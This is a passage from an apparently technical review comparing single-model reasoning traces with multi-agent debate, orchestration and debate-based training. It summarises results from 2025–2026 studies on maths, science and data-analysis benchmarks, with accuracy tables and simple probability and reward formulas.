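The experiments tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science, using only traces in which the reasoning had made a real difference to the answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump for gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times as big as the next largest, so a single sentence usually settled the answer. The boundary often came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

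Scalena and colleagues then searched the opening words of each sentence for "wait", "but", "check" and similar signs of deliberation, and found them about as often after the boundary as before it. A "wait" in a trace is therefore no evidence that the answer is still open, and a count of conflicts over a whole trace, such as the one Kim and colleagues used, will include some that did not change the answer.

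This does not contradict Boppana and colleagues' finding that backtracking appears almost only in responses where the model's predicted answer changed substantially. Their result concerns whole responses, while the boundary study concerns positions within a response. A model can change its answer halfway through a trace and keep writing "Wait" long after that.

To see how much the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat understates the later text's influence, because the model still had access to the intact reasoning before it. Even so, changing half of the numbers in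 the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers, so that text has some influence.

The study calls the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. This is partly a result of how the boundary is defined. If a late objection had overturned the answer, the largest jump would usually have come after that objection, and the boundary would have too. The empirical finding is that the boundary is often followed by a long stretch of text in which no objection overturns the answer.

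The later text can still be useful. A real check that finds no error and a check that the model only appears to make both leave the answer unchanged, so cutting off the trace can't distinguish between them. To know whether the late checks work, one would have to plant an error before the boundary and see how often the model finds it afterwards. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text has no function.

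They also trained a probe to detect the boundary from a model's activations and stop the reasoning there. On mathematics problems that resembled its training data, a cautious setting kept 98% of gpt-oss-20b's full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and only 6% of the tokens were saved, perhaps because the probe sometimes stopped the model too soon.

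The text before the boundary better supports the idea of internal deliberation. In many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics, the model was fairly confident of at least one other answer before it reached its final one. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. So the model does consider and reject possible answers, but conversational wording doesn't reliably show where this happens.

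### Perspectives that share one context

Even if better experiments confirmed that discussion inside a trace improves answers, it wouldn't follow that such discussion does the same job as several agents. All the perspectives in a trace come from the same weights, and each one continues the text written so far. A sceptical passage that checks a calculation isn't an independent opinion, because it comes after the calculation and any misreading of the question that led to it.

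A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $q$ be the chance that a checker overlooks an error, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two equally good checkers, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both overlook the error is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.3 and the checkers are independent, both miss the error 9% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.8, both miss it about 26% of the time, which is hardly better than the 30% for one checker. A second voice that raises many objections may still add little if it overlooks the same errors as the first.

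None of these studies measured $\rho$ for the perspectives within a trace. Separate copies of one model aren't fully independent either, because they share weights. When Scalena and colleagues sampled gpt-oss-20b several times on the same mathematics problem, it considered and rejected largely the same answers each time. For a typical pair of traces, 71% of the rejected answers found in either trace appeared in both.

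A trace therefore differs from a group of agents partly in degree. But a single continuous trace has no equivalent of the separate opening answers in a debate, and in the debate studies, voting among those answers produced most of the gain.

Discussion inside a trace reproduces the exchange of arguments in multi-agent debate, but not the separate answers. If it helps, it probably does so for different reasons than debate did, for example because the model searches for longer or checks a calculation with all of its working in view. That would fit with voting still helping DeepSeek's reasoning model.

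Steering is a practical way to run the direct test of substitution proposed at the start. An experimenter could add a second agent at $s=-10$, $s=0$ and $s=+10$, keeping the traces equal in length, and see whether the second agent helps most at $s=-10$. Kim and colleagues tested only a single agent at these settings and did not control for trace length.

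## Experiments that switch thinking and multi-agent structure on and off

The steering and training experiments changed how much a single model deliberated, but none included a second agent. Two studies from January 2026 tested whether deliberation replaces multi-agent structure by running small open models in all four combinations of thinking on or off and multi-agent structure on or off.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of structure with Pangu-7B, each on a different benchmark and with thinking both off and on. In its thinking mode, the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the question. A planner wrote a plan for an executor on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with very large numbers. Several agents debated the science questions of ARC-Challenge. A reviser criticised and rewrote a first solution on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

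In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a web search tool, a Python interpreter and a file reader. They compared a single agent that used all the tools itself with an orchestrator that passed each piece of tool work to a specialised sub-agent and kept a compact shared memory of the results. Their benchmarks were AIME (60 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), GAIA (practical tasks for an assistant), MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several documents) and HLE (expert questions from many fields).

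*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) reports a related experiment with larger commercial models. One agent solved logic puzzles such as sudoku, either in a single answer or move by move with a program that reported broken rules. The experiment has the same four cells, but it tests outside feedback rather than discussion because no agent reads another's output.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The interaction is the gain from structure with thinking on, minus the gain with thinking off.

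| Model, structure and benchmark | Alone, thinking off | Structure, thinking off | Alone, thinking on | Structure, thinking on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B, planning (GSM-Hard) | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 64.5 | −3.0 |
| Pangu-7B, debate (ARC-Challenge) | 86.9 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.6 | −1.9 |
| Pangu-7B, critique (HumanEval) | 84.1 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 91.5 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, orchestration (AIME) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | +15.0 |
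| Qwen3-8B, orchestration (GPQA) | 39.9 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 58.6 | +10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, orchestration (GAIA) | 15.2 | 12.7 | 21.8 | 23.0 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, orchestration (MuSiQue) | 10.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, orchestration (HLE) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rule checker (puzzles) | 0.0 | 30.0 | 28.6 | 33.3 | −25.2 |
| GPT-5.2, rule checker (puzzles) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 56.0 | +36.0 |

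### Discussing or revising one answer

For Pangu-7B, thinking and structure were substitutes on all three benchmarks. Planning raised the GSM-Hard score by 1.67 points with thinking off and lowered it by 1.36 with thinking on. Critique raised the HumanEval score by 4.87 points with thinking off and lowered it by 4.27 with thinking on. Both results meet the conditions for full replacement, since structure helped only with thinking off. Debate on ARC-Challenge doesn't meet them, because it still added 1.53 points with thinking on, down from 3.41 with thinking off. A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, since debate removed a net 26% of the errors with thinking off and 15% with thinking on.

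These differences are small given the number of questions. On HumanEval, the loss is seven problems out of 164, and the gain with thinking off was eight. If we treat the four runs as independent samples, the interaction has a standard error of about 4.6 points on HumanEval, 2.6 on GSM-Hard and 1.8 on ARC-Challenge. The interaction is then about two standard errors from zero on HumanEval and about one on the other two benchmarks. A problem-by-problem comparison might be more sensitive, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

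The choice of workflows is probably a bigger limitation. With thinking off, Li and colleagues tried four workflows on each benchmark, with these changes in percentage points:

| | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +1.67 | −7.51 | +8.53 |
| Debate among peers | +0.38 | +3.41 | +1.22 |
| Critique and revision | +6.07 | +4.95 | +4.87 |
| Debate between opponents | −13.34 | −4.35 | −5.49 |

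None of the three pairings of workflow and benchmark that were repeated with thinking on used the best workflow for that benchmark. On GSM-Hard, critique with thinking off reached 67.8%, above thinking alone (65.9%) and thinking with planning (64.5%). On ARC-Challenge, critique with thinking off reached 91.8%, slightly above both results with thinking on. Critique therefore helped at least as much as thinking on these two benchmarks, but nobody has measured the two together. HumanEval was the only benchmark where thinking alone beat every workflow.

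Li and colleagues attribute the losses to noise that further exchanges may add once a model has found a good solution by itself. Their printed example of a debate with thinking on suggests a simpler problem with how the answers were combined. Most of the three agents favoured one answer, but the agent that combined their answers chose another, despite instructions to pick the most frequent one. Counting the votes in code would have avoided this error.

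Models still do some reasoning in the conditions with thinking off. The debate and critique prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning in either mode, and models may reason without being asked. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Qwen3 models with thinking off worked on the question before answering in more than 99% of responses to open-ended questions and in 37% to 69% of responses to multiple-choice questions, depending on model size. On maths and programming problems, turning thinking off is therefore closer to shortening the reasoning than removing it, so these experiments may underestimate how much deliberation and structure overlap.

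### Delegating tool work

Żywot and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With thinking off, the orchestrator and its sub-agents did about as well as a single agent with the same tools. With thinking on in the orchestrator, the team solved 33 AIME problems and the single agent 24. On GPQA, the team answered 116 of 198 questions correctly and the single agent 90. Thinking increased the team's advantage on both benchmarks. All five interactions between thinking and structure were positive, but three were close to zero.

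Once the orchestrator was thinking, adding thinking to the sub-agents raised scores by only 1.8 points on GAIA and 1.0 on MuSiQue, and made no difference elsewhere. In a system with no thinking, turning it on in the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds per question, while turning it on in the orchestrator added only 0.6, because better planning cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. The size of the sub-agents hardly mattered either. With a thinking 8-billion-parameter orchestrator, GAIA scores stayed between 23.0% and 23.6% whether the sub-agents had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion parameters.

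One GAIA task, about a line of dialogue in an online video, shows how thinking can make delegation work. With thinking off, the orchestrator called a video-analysis tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. With thinking on, it detected that the tool was missing and found the line with one web search.

The two studies may disagree because their agents do different kinds of work. In a debate or critique, every agent works on the same question, so a model that has already checked its own answer leaves the others little to add. In delegated work, the sub-agents bring in facts and calculations that the orchestrator doesn't have, and careful thinking helps it request the right ones. The shared memory may also help. A single agent with tools rereads its whole history at every turn and used an average of 19,500 tokens per question with thinking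 on, while the team used at most 11,700.

### Whether delegation explains the difference

The tool logs don't fit this explanation. With the orchestrator's thinking on, it made no tool calls on AIME, and its calls on GPQA fell from 72 to 5 across the whole benchmark. The sub-agents only work when the orchestrator calls them, so they did almost nothing on these two benchmarks, which had the largest interactions. On MuSiQue, the orchestrator made roughly 260 to 330 calls for 200 questions in every configuration, but the interaction was only half a point.

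Żywot and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the team, keeping the orchestrator's thinking on. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the same model thinking alone, without tools, in the last row:

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Without the web searcher | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Without the coder | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| Without the shared memory | 36.7 | 50.5 |
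| One agent, no tools | 36.7 | 50.0 |

Removing the memory took away nearly all of the team's advantage over one agent without tools, while removing a sub-agent made little difference. On a problem with no tool calls, the memory holds little besides the orchestrator's first analysis of the question, which a fresh call reads before answering. The useful structure on AIME was therefore one model making a plan and then solving the problem from it.

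Pangu's planner and executor did almost the same thing on GSM-Hard, where planning lowered accuracy when thinking was on. The difference between discussion and delegation can't explain why similar workflows had opposite effects. It may still matter for tasks that need outside information, but these two studies are weak evidence that it does.

A low baseline may explain more of the benefit of multi-agent structure. In Żywot and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and no other agents solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and it solved 80% of the 30 problems from 2024, or 24 problems. Something in Żywot and colleagues' experiment seems to have lowered the model's score, and it could have been a limit on output length. Thinking increased the average time per AIME problem only from 3.7 to 4.8 seconds, which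 suggests short traces. If a limit was cutting off the model's reasoning, a second call would have let it write more, and the benefit of structure might disappear in a model that could finish its reasoning.

The choice of single-agent baseline matters less. Direct access to tools lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 44.9% to 39.9% with thinking off, and from 50.0% to 45.5% with thinking on. Żywot and colleagues attribute this to search results that led the model to abandon correct knowledge. About a third of the multi-agent team's 13-point lead with thinking on therefore comes from avoiding that harm. But tools lowered scores by about the same amount in both modes, so the interaction hardly changes when the baseline is an agent without tools, becoming +11.1 on GPQA and +16.6 on AIME.

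Chance is a more serious problem. The same rough calculation as for Pangu gives the interaction a standard error of about 12 points on AIME and 7 on GPQA. Both results are less than two standard errors from zero, and the AIME result depends on nine problems.

### Adjustable effort and feedback

On Waugh's puzzles, the interactions were large and had opposite signs. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost none of the puzzles in a single answer, but 30% when it could check its moves. With thinking on, the checker added only 4.8 points. Iteration and thinking look like substitutes here, perhaps because an agent that makes dozens of moves and reads the error messages is also reasoning at length, but outside its thinking trace.

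GPT-5.2 gained more from the checker as its reasoning effort rose:

| Effort | Single answer | With checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% | −0.3 |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% | +7.7 |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% | +14.0 |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% | +16.0 |
| Highest | 27.0% | 56.0% | +29.0 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 apparently couldn't use the feedback. An error message helps only if the model can act on it, so a positive interaction can simply mean that the model with thinking off was too weak for the task.

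The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the conditions were tested on different sets of puzzles. In the effort table, single-answer results cover 300 puzzles, while most checker results cover 30. When Waugh compared the two on identical puzzles at the highest effort, GPT-5.2 scored 20.2% with single answers and 56.0% with the checker. Opus 4.6's gains were also measured on different sets: 30 puzzles with thinking off and 84 with thinking on.

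A structured prompt to a single model can also help one kind of model and hurt another. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave eight economics questions to GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. Answers were scored from 0 to 10. A prompt to state principles, make predictions and then decide lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.40 and raised the reasoning model's by 0.31. A prompt to argue against its own conclusion, which is the closest to a debate, lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.57 and the reasoning model's by 1.47. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may not be why the prompts affected them differently.

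For debate between separate agents, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured only the cells with thinking on. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B debated for three rounds on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| | One agent | Vote of ten, before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 70% | 73% | 72% |
| Hard subjects from MMLU | 85% | 86% | 90% |

Debate used 12 to 15 times as many tokens as one agent. On MMLU it scored four points higher than the vote, so a reasoning model can still gain from reading other agents' answers, though the difference was only four questions.

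The agents changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round, compared with 20% to 70% for the three models in the main experiments, which are of similar size but don't write long traces. This would happen if internal deliberation had already done much of the revising, but also if writing a long trace just made an agent resistant to changing its answer. The models also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

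### Data analysis with frontier models

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including some of the strongest of autumn 2026, on 1,514 questions about data spread over files, databases, documents and the web. It compared a single agent that had tools with a team in which a planner assigned work to specialists and a verifier accepted or rejected the results. This is delegated tool work on a much larger scale than in the Qwen experiment.

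Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 5 points lower on average as teams than alone, at 1.7 times the cost. In one task, Astra alone needed four calls to determine whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. When Astra worked as a team, its verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that the question had no answer. But across the three models, verifiers approved 87% of wrong answers.

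GPT-5.5 also reasons by default, but orchestration raised its average accuracy by about 35 points from a baseline of 21%. Working alone, it answered 54% of questions without opening any data, and more thinking did little to change this. At high effort, it still skipped the data on 78% of questions in KramaBench, a benchmark of messy file collections. Its accuracy there rose by 4.3 points, which could be chance. Sourati and colleagues also made the single agent use a tool before answering, or make as many calls as the team, but neither change closed more than 37% of the accuracy gap with the team. The planner helped because it requested evidence that the specialists had to return.

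*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) provides a similar example from data cleaning, though it varied debate and code execution, whereas the other experiments vary multi-agent structure and thinking. Debate alone lowered a quality score from 0.814 to 0.743 because the critic raised objections that had no basis in the data. When the agents could run code and accepted only objections backed by evidence, the score rose to 0.867. Code execution without debate gave 0.801, so the benefit came from the combination. However, the experiment introduced the evidence rule together with code execution, so it can't separate their effects.

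More thinking by the orchestrator doesn't always improve delegation. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well models write instructions for a team of agents. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of 30 scenarios at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort. The difference is only three scenarios, but it doesn't support having an orchestrator think as long as possible.

GPT-5.4 comes closest to a full four-cell test with a recent commercial model, since its reasoning is off by default. Sourati and colleagues ran it without reasoning in eight setups, which combined orchestration with two other techniques, a written guide to the data and a condensed history. They then switched reasoning on for the single agent. These are the accuracies on KramaBench and on HybridDeepResearch, which combines database queries with web searches:

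| | KramaBench | HybridDeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no reasoning | 37% | 8% |
| Best of the eight setups, no reasoning | 63% | 23% |
| One agent, medium reasoning effort | 72% | 43% |

Reasoning cost about as much as orchestration and helped more. It also reduced the same fault, answering without using a tool. With reasoning on, the share of questions GPT-5.4 answered this way fell from 24% to 8% on KramaBench and from 32% to 7% on the other benchmark. GPT-5.4 was not tested with both reasoning and orchestration. With reasoning on, it nearly always looks at the data, as the three strongest models do, so adding orchestration would probably help little and might lower its score.

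## Training one model to do what a debate did

All the experiments described so far used debate or delegation while answering. Several groups have instead trained one model on debates so that it can later answer alone. If the trained model does as well as the debate, the debate's benefit didn't depend on having separate agents at run time.

Reinforcement learning on maths problems raises maths scores even without debate, so a high score for the trained model doesn't show that the debate helped. The right control is a model trained on the same problems, with the same amount of compute, using ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which presents a method for training teams of agents, includes roughly this kind of control, with one agent trained to answer in a single turn and another trained to refine its answer over several. Few studies of debate include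 such controls.

### Debates as training material

*Latent Agents*, an ACL 2026 paper, trains a model in two stages. The model first learns the structure of a debate from examples. Reinforcement learning then moves the debate out of the written text, using a reward that changes during training and a cap on response length. The resulting model matches or exceeds the performance of explicit debate with up to 93% fewer tokens. This is strong evidence that separate agents aren't needed at run time, but a comparison with debate alone can't show whether ordinary training would have done as well.

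Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, had already tried a simpler method. Three agents debate a question until they agree or a majority vote decides. The model then writes eight answers to the same question by itself, and each answer earns

$$r = 2\,[\text{answer matches the debate's}] + 0.5\,[\text{format}] + 0.5\,e^{-\text{length}/120},$$

where the bracketed terms measure the match and the formatting, and length is in tokens. No answer key is involved. These are the average accuracies in per cent over six Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters:

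| Benchmark | One agent | Debate among three | One agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.8 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| GSM-Plus (altered school maths) | 57.6 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 57.0 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.2 | 30.9 | 32.4 |

The trained model is at least as accurate as the debate on every benchmark, and on GSM-Plus it scores 8.9 points higher than the original model. But it's hard to call this an internalised debate, because the reward does little to encourage the model to argue with itself in writing. While the method extracts reasoning from the debate, the reward uses only the debate's final answer. The reward also favours short responses, with a length bonus of 0.18 for 120 tokens and almost nothing for 600.

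Since the reward needs only an answer, a vote among independent samples could have supplied one too. A test by Srivastava and colleagues gives this some support. Training on all the questions gave GSM-Plus scores 4.4 points higher, on average, than training only on those that took the agents at least one round of critique. The questions the agents agreed on immediately were also useful for training, although part of the difference may come from having more data.

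The published scores are also optimistic. The appendix gives results for six training settings on three of the benchmarks, and in 15 of 18 cases the published score equals the best of the six. On GSM-Plus, the average across the six settings is 62.5%, slightly below the debate's 63.8% in the same table. Some of those settings stopped training early, so this average understates the method's performance, but the choice of setting clearly matters. On GSM8K, one setting lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 82% to 0.15%.

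Srivastava and colleagues compared three ways of training on debate results, but their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on correct answers without a debate. They acknowledge that their method takes more resources than standard fine-tuning of a single model. The 8.9 points therefore show that a single model can reach the debate's accuracy, but they are weak evidence that debate was a good way to train it.

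*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the debate's reasoning. Five copies of a large model debated, and the researchers looked for traces in which an agent started out wrong and corrected itself after criticism. Smaller models learned from these traces, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning with a second model that scored each step. The trained models improved on a single agent by 4.8% on average but stayed slightly below the debate.

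The gains were largest on mathematics and smallest on medical questions, which depend more on knowledge. Scoring each step gave steadier gains than imitation. But in the main experiments the debaters had 32 billion parameters and the learners had 0.6 to 8 billion, so part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model, whether or not that model had debated. The only baselines were a single agent and the debate itself, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of copying a stronger model.

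### Debate after the training

If training really transfers the benefit of debate into one model, a debate among copies of the trained model should add little. Two studies make it possible to check this with the four-cell test, using training in place of thinking. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, three copies of a small model debate for two rounds. The model then learns to prefer reasoning that ended in the majority answer over reasoning that ended in a minority one. The table averages the published accuracies:

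| | Untrained, alone | Untrained, debating | Trained, alone | Trained, debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava (GSM-Plus, five models) | 54.7 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Samanta (three maths sets, four models) | 32.7 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 59.2 |

In both studies, the trained model alone did at least as well as the untrained models debating. In Srivastava's study, the gain from debate fell after training from 6.8 points to 0.2, or to 1.4 with the best of four debate settings, so training seems to have fully replaced debate. In Samanta's, the gain fell only from 13.7 points to 12.6.

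Voting is the most likely reason for the difference. Samanta's debates ended in a majority vote, and the agents wrote at most 256 tokens each with high randomness, so their individual answers varied a lot. Training improved those answers, but they still varied enough for a vote to help. Samanta and colleagues report that a debate gives a richer training signal than a single round of voting, but the gain from debate at run time may still come largely from voting. A trained model that matches the original debate's accuracy could therefore still gain from a new debate.

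### Reasoning written as a dialogue

Discussion-like text can appear in training even when nothing rewards it. *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead requested it through a system prompt, which instructed the reasoning model QwQ-32B to set a scene, invent characters and have them discuss the problem. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on the dialogue itself.

They tested the model on one question at a time and on bundles of up to ten unrelated questions in a single prompt. The original QwQ coped badly with bundles. Sometimes it answered only the first question, and sometimes it kept switching between questions without finishing any. These are the accuracies in per cent:

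| | Original QwQ | Trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One question, all benchmarks | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Ten questions, all benchmarks | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| One question, AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| Eight questions, AIME 2024 | 35.1 | 50.0 |

Dialogue slightly lowered accuracy on single questions but helped when the model had to keep several tasks apart. If disagreement were the source of the benefit, debate between characters should have helped on single questions too. A printed example is closer to dividing up work than to debating an answer, with one set of characters discussing one question in a "Quantum Café" and a new set discussing the next in a "Theoretical Physics Hall".

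The original QwQ had no further training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dialogue format from that of the extra reinforcement learning. Shu and colleagues don't report a control in which a second copy of QwQ was trained for equally long on the same problems in its usual style.

### Training a model to use other agents' answers

The opposite approach keeps the debate and trains the model to benefit from it. Earlier studies found that debate improved little on voting, but their models had not been trained to read other agents' solutions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added that training.

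For each training problem, the model writes eight solutions. In the better version of the method, a program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both, in random order, and writes four or eight new solutions. Correct solutions earn +1 and incorrect ones −1, in both rounds. The control model had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problem set, with the same algorithm but no second round. Both then took part in debates among five copies, with one round of revision. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems:

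| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

After ordinary training, debate changed the result of the vote by less than a point. After self-debate training, it added 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points in the three models. The gain grew with model size, the opposite of capability saturation, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

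Liu and colleagues explain the change by extending the belief model from *Debate or Vote* so that an agent also judges the arguments it reads. Its critique adds belief of weight $m$, with share $u$ on the correct answer. With total belief $S$, share $p$ and $n$ answers read, as before, the expected new share is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{m(u-p)}{S+n+m}.$$

With $S=10$, $n=5$ and $p=0.6$, as in the earlier example, a critique with $m=5$ and $u=0.8$ raises the expected share to $0.6 + 1/20 = 0.65$. If $u$ equals $p$, debate leaves the expected share at 0.6, as it does without the critique, and if $u$ is lower than $p$, debate reduces it. Self-debate training is meant to raise $u$. Even with a higher $u$, each further round helps less, because $S$ keeps growing and the agents' answers become more alike.

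These results are good evidence that a model trained only to solve problems alone uses other agents' messages poorly. Some of the disappointing results for debate may therefore reflect a lack of practice, which a long trace wouldn't supply by itself. But the amounts of training compute weren't equal. The second round increases the number of responses by half for the smallest model and doubles it for the other two. An ordinary model with twice as many attempts per problem might have closed some of the gap.

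Self-debate training also made the models better on their own. Qwen3-8B's average for a single answer rose from 52.7% to 56.3%. A larger vote reached 65.0%, above the 61.6% for debate among five. The vote used 32 samples per problem on three of the problem sets and four on the other, while the debate used ten calls per problem. The comparison wasn't matched, but it suggests that more samples could still improve voting.

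Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained separate agents for the two jobs. They started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Three generators learned to solve problems, and three critics learned to answer after reading the generators' solutions. A critic's training signal was

$$A = 2\,(\text{critic correct} - \text{share of generators correct}) + \text{length bonus},$$

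where the first term in the brackets is 1 or 0. Leaving length aside, a correct critic earns 1.33 if one generator in three was right and nothing if all three were. A wrong critic loses 0.67 in the first case and 2 in the second. The signal thus rewards critics for repairing errors and punishes them most for spoiling good answers.

The main results cover five sets of maths problems. The score after debate is the critics' average accuracy, without a vote:

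| Model | One agent | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.1 | 39.9 | 3.8 |
| Trained for debate | 36.7 | 41.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary training, STILL-3 data | 36.3 | 41.3 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary training, DeepScaleR data | 36.9 | 40.5 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary training of all weights, DeepScaleR | 39.3 | 44.3 | 5.0 |

For the first three trained models in the table, training changed only small add-on sets of weights. The two models with ordinary training had somewhat more of these weights than all six debate agents together. This is the closest any of these studies comes to equal training resources, though the amounts of data differed. The debate-trained model did better than one of the two and was statistically indistinguishable from the other. The model with ordinary training of all its weights did better still, and debate improved its results almost as much as it improved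 those of the debate-trained model, even though it had not been trained to debate.

MADA-RL supports the idea that debate needs special training less strongly than Liu's study does. Replacing the critics' special signal with the usual one lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for copies of the untrained model in the same role.

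Even without debate training, the reasoning model gained 3.8 points from reading other solutions, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. A second look therefore still helped after the model's own deliberation, but it took many tokens. After debate training, the six calls used 33,818 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their method with voting or with one strong model at the same inference budget.

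### Turning agents into skills

A developer can also merge agents without any training. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, does this by rewriting each agent's role as a skill, meaning a short description plus instructions for one kind of work. (This is Xiaoxiao Li, who didn't take part in the Pangu experiments.) A team made up of a decomposer, a solver and a verifier becomes one call, in which the model writes a section for each job. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were as follows:

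| Benchmark | Team accuracy | Merged accuracy | Team tokens | Merged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

Token use fell by 54% on average and waiting time by half, mainly because the agents no longer had to reread the task and one another's work. The programming scores mean little because they measure only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked. The comparison also lacks a single agent with a plain prompt, so we can't tell whether the roles were necessary in either the team or the merged version.

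Li claims that a team can be merged only if its agents use the same model, share their full history and can work in sequence. A writer and a critic who take turns meet these conditions. According to Li, independent sampling and debate between opponents don't, because a single call can't reproduce answers written without sight of one another or agents with opposed aims. The experiments tested only teams that met the conditions, so they are better evidence about replacing simple orchestration than about replacing debate.

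Merging can also fail when there are too many skills. Li gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o lists of 5 to 200 skill descriptions and asked them to pick the right one for a task. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. For a list of $N$ skills, the fitted curve is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1+(N/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a short list, $\kappa$ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. The halfway point was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li calls this a phase transition, but the curve declines smoothly.

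Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of pairs such as "calculate the sum" and "compute the average", accuracy dropped by 18% to 30%. Grouping the skills and choosing a group first seemed to help with long lists. Using separate agents wouldn't avoid the problem, because an orchestrator that picks from 200 agents by their descriptions has to make the same choice.

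## April 2026: one agent against several with equal thinking tokens

In most of the comparisons so far, a team of agents did more thinking in total than the agent working alone. Tran and Kiela gave both the same budget, testing one agent and five multi-agent designs at six levels from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question. On average, the single agent scored higher than every team at budgets of 500 tokens or more.

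The questions came from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, two benchmarks in which a model has to chain facts. To answer a four-hop question, a model might have to identify the company that made a certain car, then the company's founder, the town where the founder was born, and that town's first mayor. The published prompts have a slot for the question but none for source documents, so the models apparently had to recall the facts.

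Tran and Kiela used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were the multi-agent designs:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, a separate call carries out each step after reading the earlier results, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner sets independent subtasks, workers solve them side by side, and an aggregator combines the results.
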